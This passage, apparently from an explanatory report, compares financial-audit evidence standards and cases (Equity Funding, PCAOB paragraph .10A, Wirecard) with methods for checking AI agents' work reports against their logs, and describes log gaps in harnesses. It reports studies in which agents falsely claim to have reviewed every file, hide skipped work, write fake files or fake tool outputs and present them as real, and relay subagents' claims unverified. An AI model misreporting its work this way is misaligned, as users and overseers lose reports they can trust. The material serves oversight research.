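The AICPA committee concluded that auditing standards were adequate, except for some observations about confirming policies with policyholders and about dealings between related companies. It believed that customary procedures, "properly applied", would have given a reasonable degree of assurance of detecting the fraud. Properly applying them meant preparing the list of loans under the auditor's control, with full names and numbers, and tracing a sample of policies to the premiums collected.

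The committee also argued that no standard can remove the risk of deception. An auditor can confirm a debt with the debtor, then check that the signature is genuine, that the signer had authority to sign, and so on. Each step costs money and still leaves something that could be forged. The auditor has to stop somewhere, and will stop fairly early if there are no grounds for suspicion.

Robertson, writing two years earlier, saw a gap in the standards. No auditor had confirmed a policy with a policyholder before the rumours began, and the profession's new guide to life insurance audits, published in December 1972, did not require it. Robertson predicted that the profession would almost certainly call for such a requirement. The committee did not call for one. It explained that auditors had not considered confirming policies particularly useful, since insurers rarely have a reason to overstate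 what they owe. But it acknowledged that reinsurance could give them a reason, said that auditors should sometimes confirm policies in such cases, and recommended that the profession consider clarifying the guide.

The committee did not investigate what the auditors had done, so it could not establish that they had applied the standards badly. Two of its five members objected to publishing the report while lawsuits were continuing, partly because readers might infer that the audits were deficient.

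*United States v. Weiner* (1978) provides much stronger evidence on that point. In that case the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the fraud convictions of three men who had audited the parent company, one of whom had later become its treasurer. Company officers testified that many false entries had no supporting papers, so any attempt to check them would have failed. In one audit, a junior auditor estimated the total of the loan list from a few of its pages and found that it fell far short of the stated total. Staff had inserted an extra $10 million. The company gave the auditor's superior, Solomon Block, an invented explanation, and he apparently looked no further. Block had also remarked to a company officer that some confirmations had arrived in envelopes with unlikely postmarks.

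The committee's view is therefore well supported for the loans. Ordinary procedures were enough, and one had worked before a senior auditor dropped the matter. Better standards would have done little about auditors who, as the jury found, had knowingly taken part. The critics have the better case on the policies. Tracing premiums through two companies' books might have exposed the false policies, but asking policyholders, which the standards did not require, was simpler and more direct.

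### When two records agree

As in the receivables case, agreement between records is weak evidence if they would probably have agreed anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can produce a file for 98% of its real policies and, by forging papers on request, for 95% of its false ones. Finding a file is then only about 1.03 times as likely for a real policy as for a false one, so a file barely changes the odds that the policy is real. If telephone calls to policyholders confirm 90% of real policies but only 5% of false ones, a confirmation is 18 times as likely for a real policy as for a false one.

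A mismatch between records written by the same party can reveal a careless fraud, as the two subsidiaries' books could have done. But a party that wants to deceive can make its records match, so agreement between records is evidence only to the extent that different parties wrote them. Those parties must also have got their information independently, and the reinsurers had not.

An AI agent that can create files could do the Maple Drive office's work in seconds. If a reviewer asks for the output of a test the agent reported running, the agent may be able to write a convincing output file even if the test never ran.

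## Case 3: bank data and invoices that reach the auditor through the company

Outsiders write many of the documents that auditors use, but the company under audit often receives them first. For example, a supplier emails an invoice, and the company saves the PDF and gives the auditor a copy months later. This is better evidence than a payments list the company wrote itself, because the supplier had its own reasons to get the bill right. But anyone at the company with a PDF editor could have changed $1,900 to $19,000 before the auditor saw it.

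For years the PCAOB's standards had no specific requirement for outside evidence that reaches the auditor through the company. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 now covers this evidence when the company supplies it in electronic form. For most companies, the paragraph first applies to the 2026 accounts. The standard gives cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders as examples.

### What paragraph .10A requires

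The auditor first has to find out where the company got the information and how it received, stored and processed it. The auditor then tests whether the company changed the information and evaluates the effect of any changes. As with the company's own reports, the auditor can test the relevant controls instead.

In the release that accompanied the rule, the PCAOB describes two ways to look for changes. The auditor can compare the information with what the company originally received, such as the purchase order a customer sent, or with information obtained directly from the outside source. Using the company's copy is usually quicker, but someone may have altered that copy too.

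Some changes to the information are harmless, such as the PCAOB's example of converting European dates to the American format. Deleting records or altering amounts, quantities or customer details can make the information unreliable.

Paragraph .10A is narrower than paragraph .10 because the auditor tests only whether the company modified the information. An invoice on which the supplier overcharged by mistake would pass if the company had not changed it. The boundary is blurry, though. One commenter on the draft pointed out that companies often process outside information so heavily that it becomes information they produced. If a company's software matches a bank payment to an invoice, the amount came from the bank but the company produced the match.

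### Would auditors have to test every PDF?

The audit profession supported the aim of the PCAOB's 2023 draft rule but disliked its wording, which would have had auditors test the company's controls or its "procedures". The Center for Audit Quality (2023) asked that auditors also be allowed to test the information directly, since a company's controls might be ineffective or too imprecise to rely on.

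The PCAOB added that option, but the Center for Audit Quality (2024) then worried that the final text required auditors to test every outside document they got from the company, which could mean hundreds or thousands of PDFs and screenshots in one audit. The Center thought this conflicted with paragraph .09, under which auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents. It also asked what an auditor could compare an invoice with if the invoice had only existed as a PDF, and warned that companies might have to create controls just to satisfy their auditors.

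The SEC, which has to approve PCAOB standards, approved the amendments in August 2024. In its order, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024), it replied that auditors could still adjust their testing to the risk, that an original record can itself be electronic, and that companies would not need new controls just for the auditor. The point about electronic originals is only a partial answer. If the company holds the only copy of a PDF that the auditor can get, the auditor has nothing to compare it with and would have to contact the supplier or test the controls.

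The SEC also encouraged the PCAOB to publish guidance. Eleven months later, the Center for Audit Quality (2025) complained that none had appeared and asked for paragraph .10A to take effect a year later than planned. The PCAOB kept the original date, but its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), issued that September, described when auditors can skip the separate test for modification.

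An auditor can skip this test after concluding that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. The auditor must base that conclusion on the risk of a serious error in that part of the accounts, the importance of the information to the audit plan, and the results of other audit work, including what the auditor learned about how the company handles the information. The text of paragraph .10A stays the same. The PCAOB has only committed not to treat the missing test as a violation in its inspections and enforcement.

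This seems a sensible compromise, since checking thousands of small invoices for tampering would cost a lot and rarely find anything. But an auditor who underestimates the risk will also skip the test that might have corrected the mistake.

### Three examples from PCAOB staff

The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (October 2025) applies the rule to supplier invoices, bank data and tax rates.

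The invoices support a company's operating expenses. The company has many suppliers, none of them related to it, and each expense is a small fraction of the year's total. Suppliers send PDF invoices, which the company stores without processing. The auditor considers the risk of a serious error low and each invoice fairly unimportant. The auditor concludes that the possibility of harmful modification is remote, so no separate test is necessary.

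This reasoning is convincing for accidental changes, because nothing in the process would alter a stored PDF, but less so for deliberate ones. Equity Funding's staff forged papers when auditors asked for them, and an auditor who knew only how the company normally stored its files would not have known about the forgeries. A forged invoice is also not really outside information, but the auditor can't tell that from its category. Paragraph .09 still requires extra work if there are signs that a document may not be authentic, and when the risk of fraud is higher, the auditor could hardly call the chance of modification remote.

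In the bank example, the auditor is testing whether recorded sales happened and considers the risk moderate. The auditor compares every settled sale with data on customers' payments, which the bank sends to the company daily through an automated feed. Software then converts the data into a format that the company's accounting system can store. Here the auditor does need to test whether the data was modified, because the company has processed it and comparing it with sales would not show that it still matches what the bank sent.

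Suppose the bank reports a $12,500 payment from one customer and the conversion software assigns it to another. The total is still right, but a sale that nobody has paid for now appears settled. The staff suggest comparing a selection of the converted payments with the bank statements, testing the controls over the feed, or both. Selecting from the converted payments is suitable for testing whether sales happened, but it would miss payments that the conversion dropped.

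The company also downloaded the bank statements from the bank's website. In the example, the auditor has already established the statements' reliability while auditing the company's cash. Without that work, the comparison would show only that two files from the company agree.

The tax example involves a file of official tax rates for every jurisdiction where the company operates. Each quarter the company's tax manager downloads the rates and types them into the tax system, which later produces the file. As part of recalculating the company's tax, the auditor compares the rates in the file with those on the tax authorities' websites. This comparison also reveals any change to the rates, so no other test is needed.

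Retyping is probably more error-prone than any other handling in the examples, but errors in the tax rates are easy to find because the originals are public. The bank data needs more separate work because its originals are not public and the risk is higher. The invoices get the least checking, mainly because an error in any one of them would hardly matter.

### Asking the bank directly

An auditor can ask an outside party for evidence directly, so that it doesn't pass through the company. *AS 2310*, the PCAOB's standard on confirmation, requires the auditor to choose the items to confirm, send the request directly to a knowledgeable outside party and get the reply directly from that party. If the reply goes to someone else, such as the company's finance department, the auditor should ask the outside party to resend it directly to the auditor. The standard also lists signs that a reply may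 be unreliable, such as coming from a different address than the one on the request.

For cash that others hold for the company, the auditor must either get a confirmation or look directly at information the outside party maintains. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation* notes that some financial institutions allow read-only access to balances or transactions. For unpaid customer invoices, but not for cash, the standard allows an auditor who has good reason to think neither method is feasible to use documents that the company received from outside.

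Auditors often use another firm's electronic service to send requests and receive replies. They have to check that the service has working controls against interception and alteration. They must not use it if the company could override those controls, for example because it owns part of the service.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020 after €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. It had claimed to hold the money in escrow accounts, where a third party holds money on someone else's behalf. PCAOB standards did not govern its audits, but the case shows why the source of a confirmation matters.

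For several years, much of the money was supposedly at OCBC, a Singapore bank, controlled by a trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted and Sentenced for Falsification of Accounts* (2026), a Citadelle director issued 13 letters to Wirecard, its subsidiaries and its auditors between March 2016 and April 2018, falsely confirming that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion for the group. A Singapore court convicted him in September 2025 and later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Singapore Law Watch's *Briton sentenced to jail in January over Wirecard linked offences* reports that he planned to appeal.

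Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not check with the bank OCBC between 2016 and 2018, according to people with first-hand knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Fortune (2020) reports that OCBC later denied that either Wirecard or the trustee ever had an escrow account there.

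EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Those laws may explain why the bank could not answer an auditor's letter, but a genuine trustee could presumably have authorised it to reply, and a refusal to do so would have been a warning. The article also describes how a statement by the trustee in 2016 sent Wirecard's managers looking for an explanation. The trustee then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash, so the evidence that settled the doubt about his earlier statement came from the trustee himself.

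Wirecard later claimed the money was in the Philippines, and EY saw statements for accounts there. In June 2020 two banks told EY they could not match the account numbers to any accounts, according to DW's *Wirecard shares plunge as €1.9 billion goes missing*. Fortune reports that the Philippine banks called the statements spurious.

EY described an elaborate fraud involving people at several institutions and argued that even very robust audit procedures might not uncover one. A corrupt bank employee could indeed confirm a false balance, but a direct request to OCBC would not have had to overcome anything so elaborate, so the argument does little to excuse the audits of 2016 to 2018. The German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 for breaching its professional duties in those audits and barred it from taking on new clients "of public interest" for two years, The Independent reports, though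 EY could appeal. A criminal court in Munich is due to give its verdict on the alleged fraud on January 14, 2027, after a four-year trial, according to dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

### Where a tool's output ranks

An agent log also contains information from outside sources that passed through an intermediary. Suppose a company's agent pays a supplier $6,300 through a bank's payment service. The service returns a message with the amount, the payee and a reference number. The harness saves the message in the log, and the agent writes in its final report that it paid the supplier.

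The PCAOB has not published guidance on such evidence. Its agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes staff guidance on companies' and auditors' use of AI, which the PCAOB calls "super intelligence", but no project to amend AS 1105. For now, the ranking has to come from the reasoning behind paragraphs .08 and .10A.

By that reasoning, the bank's message in the log is better evidence than the agent's own statement. A language model can write that it made a payment without having called the bank. A false bank message would appear in the log as a tool output only if something went wrong in the harness or someone tampered with the file. But the logged message is weaker evidence than a record the reviewer gets from the bank, because it has passed through the harness, which might have shortened it, converted it to another format or filed it under the wrong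 tool call. Removing colour codes from a test program's output does no harm, but cutting the last 200 lines could remove the failed tests.

This ranking assumes that an outsider runs the tool and that the agent cannot edit the log. But many tools run on the same computer as the agent. If the agent writes a file saying that all tests passed and then uses a tool to read it, the harness may record the output perfectly, even though the agent wrote the content. The reviewer therefore has to check who produced the content of each output, as well as whether the log labels it as a tool's. Case 5 covers measurements of how much readers overrate tool outputs and agents' narration.

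The PCAOB staff's examples suggest how much testing a logged output needs. A reviewer might accept the output of a routine web search without a separate test if the harness stores outputs unchanged, the agent has no access to the log and little depends on the result. Logged payments are more like the bank feed, especially if the harness converts the bank's messages. The reviewer could compare a selection of payments with the bank's records or test the controls over the harness. If an agent looked up an official tax rate, the reviewer could look up the same rate.

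An unmodified output can still fail to support the agent's claim. If the bank's message meant only that it had accepted the payment for processing, the bank might have rejected the payment an hour later. The bank's statement would show whether the money left the account. The reviewer should get the statement through a separate read-only login, because a statement downloaded by the agent would also pass through the harness.

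## Case 4: agents' final reports compared with their transcripts

An agent's final report is often easier to test than a supplier's invoice because the log of the same run is usually available. If the agent writes that it read a file, the log should contain a tool call that opened the file and an output with text from it. Two large studies from autumn 2026 compared reports with logs, one using tasks built for the study and the other using developers' ordinary work. Both treat the log as correct, an assumption that Case 5 examines.

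### Five file-review tasks

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes OverclaimBench, a test in which agents review collections of files and are asked to explain in their reports how they scoped the review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
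|---|---:|---:|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 | A permission check covers only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
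| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup has been failing for weeks but reports success |

The tasks were long but possible. The tools worked, and the researchers checked that each collection would fit in the context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of the eight commercial models. These were Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 (luna, terra and sol), Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each ran in its developer's own harness. Four other models, which had downloadable weights, ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. Every model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three software tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

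To find out what an agent had read, a program searched the agent's tool outputs for lines that appear in only one file of the collection. If it found such a line, it counted that file as touched. The agent could have opened the file, searched it or printed fifty files at once, but seeing the file's name in a directory listing was not enough. The rule is generous, since one line from a thousand-line file is enough. That makes it a sound basis for rejecting a claim to have read a file, because an agent that saw none of the file's distinctive lines can hardly have read it.

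When an agent had left files untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's report alongside a list of those files. Claude classed the report as an admission if the agent disclosed that it had left files untouched, an overclaim if the agent falsely claimed a full review, and an omission if the agent did neither.

### Most agents did not disclose the gap

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 213 it did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The agent disclosed the gap in only the remaining 152.

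Some agents claimed to have read far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5 saw text from one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In the release task, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". The defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it never opened.

The omissions are harder to spot. In one release check, GPT-5.6 terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true. A reader would naturally assume the agent had read them all, but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show its text to the model.

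Agents can report a gap properly. In one proof review, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the number it had read in each folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap in its account.

The models differ mainly in how they mislead. The percentages in this table are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Left the gap undisclosed | Misleading in total |
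|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
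| GPT-5.6 terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

Grok's reports usually didn't state how much it had read, so counting only explicit false claims would make it look like the most honest model by a wide margin. Reports from Opus 5 and Fable 5 almost always included a claim about this, and the claim was more often false than true.

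These rates come from demanding reviews and do not represent agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They made the collections large and scattered partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects they could have reported (720 of 1,237), compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

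The main cause of the misses was unread text, not the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap did worst, missing 76.8% of defects, but many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. The ratio of 1.8 is only a rough figure because it pools tasks of very different difficulty. Still, a false claim of full coverage gives the recipient no reason to check the text the agent skipped, which an honest partial review would have pointed out.

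Touching every file did not guarantee a thorough review either. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Agents also sometimes read a defect without noticing it. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof to sign off, some runs approved it after restating the flawed step in its correct form. In those reports, the model claimed that every step was justified, although the flawed step was the only one without a justification. Counting touched files could not detect that kind of false claim.

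### Handing work to subagents

Many harnesses let an agent pass parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, and combine their answers. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of this delegation on six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in half of them and prohibiting them in the rest.

The work improved with subagents. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

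Although the percentage rose, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so a user who wants fewer of them should probably still prefer subagents. The rise may partly reflect which reviews stayed incomplete, and may also occur because a lead agent lacks information about what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its system card for Opus 5 (a developer's published account of how it tested a model), that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An audit partner makes the same mistake by signing off a junior's work without looking at the file.

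### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. The developers had opted in to logging and worked in public code repositories.

The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could, which gave 467 reports. They dropped 16 that fell outside the study's scope and 16 whose status they could not settle, leaving 435. One researcher then compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and a second verified the labels. A claim counted as faithful if the records supported its full scope, and as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went identifiably further than they did. The lack of a test alone did not make a claim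 unfaithful, and claims that the records could not settle stayed unresolved.

By these rules, 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%, contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 contained exactly one and 57 contained three or more. The true share in the sample could be higher, because the count excludes unresolved claims and any that the researchers failed to extract. Yang and colleagues also caution that the figure is not an estimate for SWE-chat as a whole. For example, taking one report per session makes a report from a long session less likely to be selected than one from a short session.

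To find out what agents get wrong, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories, with a few claims in more than one:

- Overstated task success made up 69.3%. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the change the user was waiting for had not arrived.
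- Misreported observations made up 13.3%. An agent that added four files to a list of six reported a new total of 14.
- Faulty technical explanations made up 12.4%. An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording when nothing it had observed singled out that component.
- Misattributed evidence made up 8.3%. An agent reported its fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check on the previous version.

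In many of these cases the agents had done real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the server was healthy, but the agents drew conclusions that this evidence did not support. A reviewer who looked only for signs of activity in the log would therefore have accepted the reports.

The shares cover only mistakes that users noticed, and unnoticed ones may be different. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), the failures that 73 experienced users rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are perceptions, but they suggest that complaints are a poor guide to which false claims matter most.

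### Why 80.4% and 37.24% are not comparable

The two headline rates have different denominators. The 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews, while the 37.24% is a share of all sampled reports, including those on work the agent finished. Of all 1,140 OverclaimBench runs, 54.6% ended in a misleading report.

The two studies also count different things. Smyth and colleagues looked only at which files the agent had read, and counted a report as misleading if it didn't mention a gap in that reading. Yang and colleagues looked at claims about anything the agent had done or found, but didn't count reports that merely left something out. The tasks differed too. OverclaimBench used tasks on which agents tend to stop early, whereas the SWE-chat sessions recorded whatever work developers were doing.

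OverclaimBench gives a rate of 35.9% over all runs when only explicit false claims are counted. This is close to 37.24% only by coincidence, because the two studies test for different errors. An agent in the first study could miscount the defects it found and still pass, while an agent in the second could be flagged for a single wrong number in an otherwise accurate report.

### Other tests and the newest models

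Earlier experiments tested whether agents would admit that they could not complete an impossible task. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested 11 models, which are now well out of date, on 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. When an agent could not open the file it needed, it failed to report this in 27.5% of runs with GPT-4.1, the lowest rate, and 97.5% with Kimi K2, the highest. Some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the downloaded one.

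*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music applications, with added pressure such as a message from a supposed authority or a limit on queries. In one task, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original name, emailed that file and reported that it had sent the printable label. This run got a higher task-completion score than one in which the agent told the user about the problem.

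A judge model found misleading reports in 24.84% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 14.98% of GPT-5.6 sol's, 1.73% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. These percentages exclude runs without a clear verdict, which made up 15% of GPT-6 Astra's total. On OverclaimBench, however, 59% of Opus 5's incomplete reviews came with misleading reports. A failed email produces an error message that the agent can repeat to the user, but the log has no such message for the 46 files that an agent never opened.

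Developers also run their own tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Digital Applied (2026) cites a test in the Fable 5 card in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. That is a great improvement, but it contrasts with Fable 5's 75.5% in the table above. The difference may be because the failures in the coding session were again easy to see.

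For more recent models, the developers' statements are general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has extended its alignment testing to longer tasks and impossible tasks, and that the testing still has limits. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but this finding concerned system prompts that asked the model to assert things it knew to be false. None of these statements gives a rate of false completion claims.

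### False claims and intent

Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour deception, although they judge only what the agent reported, not what it intended. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, prefer the term "completion unfaithfulness" for the behaviour that Guo and colleagues studied, and treat it as a mismatch between report and log. Smyth and colleagues also define overclaiming without reference to intent. Leaving intent out of the definition is more useful for testing. An auditor can establish that a payments list omits 25 payments long before finding out whether the omission was deliberate, and the list is unusable in the meantime.

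Training could plausibly produce misleading reports without any intent to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that it rewards reports that look successful, because the people or programs that grade an agent's work often can't see whether it did everything it claims, but they did not test this. They note that OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to such grading, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure honestly. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

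### Checking a report claim by claim

The two studies suggest a procedure that anyone with the log can follow. The reviewer splits the report into claims that could be true or false independently, identifies the log entries that would settle each one, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

Suppose the agent that fixed the login system had written a longer report: "The login system now rejects empty passwords. I checked all 12 files that use the login function, and all 48 tests pass. The fix is live." The log entries here are invented too.

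| Claim | Evidence needed | What the log contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system rejects empty passwords | A trial with an empty password after the last edit | A passing test of this case, run after the last edit | Supported |
| The agent checked all 12 files | A list of the files, and text from each | A search that lists 12 files, and text from 9 | Contradicted |
| All 48 tests pass | The full test output after the last edit | Output that stops after test 31 | Unresolved |
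| The fix is live | A record that names the version now running | A health check that names no version | Unresolved |

The reviewer should decide what evidence each claim needs before reading the log. Otherwise, the reviewer can easily mistake a healthy server for proof that the fix is live. The order of events also matters, because a test that passed before the last edit is weak evidence about the final code. A claim about "all" of something needs a complete list of the group and evidence on each member.

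The evidence should come from outputs that the harness recorded. In one of Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the real tool outputs were error messages, but the agent's own message contained what looked like tool outputs, including return numbers.

An unresolved claim has not passed. The reviewer could run the 48 tests again or check the version on the server. Asking the agent would add little, for the same reason that an auditor can't rely on inquiry alone. Yang and colleagues would probably have labelled the last claim unfaithful, because the agent asserted more than its records established. That stricter label is better for judging whether the agent reports carefully, but "unresolved" is more accurate for deciding whether the fix is live, because the fix may well be live.

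Some claims are too vague to mark. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21 of them, and it is hard to say what "cross-checked" means here. Under the second duty in paragraph .10, such a report is not precise enough to use. Yang and colleagues propose that agents state which version a claim concerns, under what conditions they checked it, which record supports it and what remains unchecked. Reports in that form would be much easier to test, though nobody has yet shown that they lead to better decisions.

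These checks all start from the report, so they cannot find what it leaves out, just as a sample from a payments list cannot find payments missing from the list. Many of the 213 omissions in OverclaimBench could go undetected even if every claim were marked as supported. The reviewer also has to start from the user's request and look for each requested item in the report, then search the log for failures, deleted tests and abandoned steps that the report should have mentioned. Starting from the request would have immediately exposed the omission in one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions to a music collection that the user wanted, abandoned the removals, marked the job complete and reported only the additions.

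### Using a model to do the checking

Checking a long log by hand takes time, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It identifies the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the log and returns a verdict with the supporting evidence. Its instructions are based on the four categories of false claim. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

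On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. An F1 score combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that are detected. Most claims are faithful and easy to recognise as such, so the average makes both methods look better than they are.

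The published percentages imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of these and raised about 42 false alarms, while the baseline missed about 195 and raised about 78. Since both used the same model, the gain came from the procedure. Some of the false alarms were arguably just strict judgments. In one, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file, which the command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed.

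A detector with these error rates is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but replacing the reviewer with it would be risky because it misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. The test also excluded claims that the human annotators could not resolve, which a reviewer will encounter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

Most of the other figures in this case also depend on a model's judgement. Smyth and colleagues had their judge repeat each of its 774 verdicts eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreement was over whether a report had claimed full coverage or had only failed to disclose the gap, which does not affect the 80.4% figure. This consistency shows that chance played little part in the verdicts, but a judge can be consistently wrong. The judge in Zhang and colleagues'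 study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models under test. OverclaimBench's 67.9% figure is more reliable because a program counted the files the agents touched.

### Contradictions that depend on a complete log

A log can contradict an agent's report through its entries or through missing entries. For example, an agent may report that all tests passed when the final test output lists three failures. An agent may also report reading 240 files when the log contains text from only one, but this is a contradiction only if the log would have recorded reads of the other 239.

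This was a practical problem for OverclaimBench because the harnesses store subagents' activity separately, and each product does so differently. The researchers had to collect those records and add them to the main transcript before counting. In one planning run, Claude Fable 5 reported that seven parallel readers had covered all 519 documents, and the combined records confirmed it. A reviewer who had only the lead agent's log would have found few of those documents there and might have marked an accurate claim as false.

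## Case 5: agent transcripts compared with a record kept outside the agent's software

The comparisons in Case 4 assumed the agent log was correct, but a reviewer should test the log too, because it can omit tool calls. In November 2026, Dai and colleagues used SWE-agent, an open-source harness for coding agents, to run GPT-5.5 on software bugs 28 times. They passed all traffic between the harness and the model through a separate program that kept its own copy. The copies contained 412 tool calls. SWE-agent's logs lacked 37 of them, about 9%, and 19 of the 28 logs were missing at least one call.

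SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time, and 21 of the missing calls came in replies that contained several. Another 14 included a time-limit setting that SWE-agent rejects. In both cases, SWE-agent refused the calls, sent the model an error message and left the exchange out of the log. The researchers could not explain the other two missing calls, but nobody had tampered with the logs.

A refused call does not change any files, so these gaps probably involved attempts rather than finished actions. Attempts can matter too. If an agent asked to delete a customer database and the harness refused only because the request came bundled with another one, the database's owner would want to know. A reviewer could also wrongly mark an agent's statement as false because the log omitted something the agent had tried.

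Of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, 33 omitted or mislabelled something in a way that could mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. Nobody could have learned this from the logs alone, because a log with a missing call looks the same as a complete one.

### Sixteen frameworks without a second writer

None of the sixteen frameworks in the source-code review described earlier kept a record that an outsider could check. Dai and colleagues also graded how well each framework protected its session log on a five-step scale. Fourteen were on the lowest step, for software that keeps no lasting log or that rewrites or deletes its log in normal operation. The other two, aider and DeepSeek's harness, were one step higher because they only add to their logs. None reached the middle step, which requires a second writer outside the framework. The review included OpenAI's Codex and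 Google's Gemini CLI but not Anthropic's Claude Code, whose source code is not public.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, which runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained logs to signed ones. It found some form of tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches it surveyed. The two scales give priority to different properties. A harness that signed its own log would reach the top of the scale in *Auditable Agents*, but presumably only the second step in the other study, because the harness would still be the only writer. Which scale is more useful to an auditor depends on what a signature or a hash chain can prove.

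### How a hash chain works

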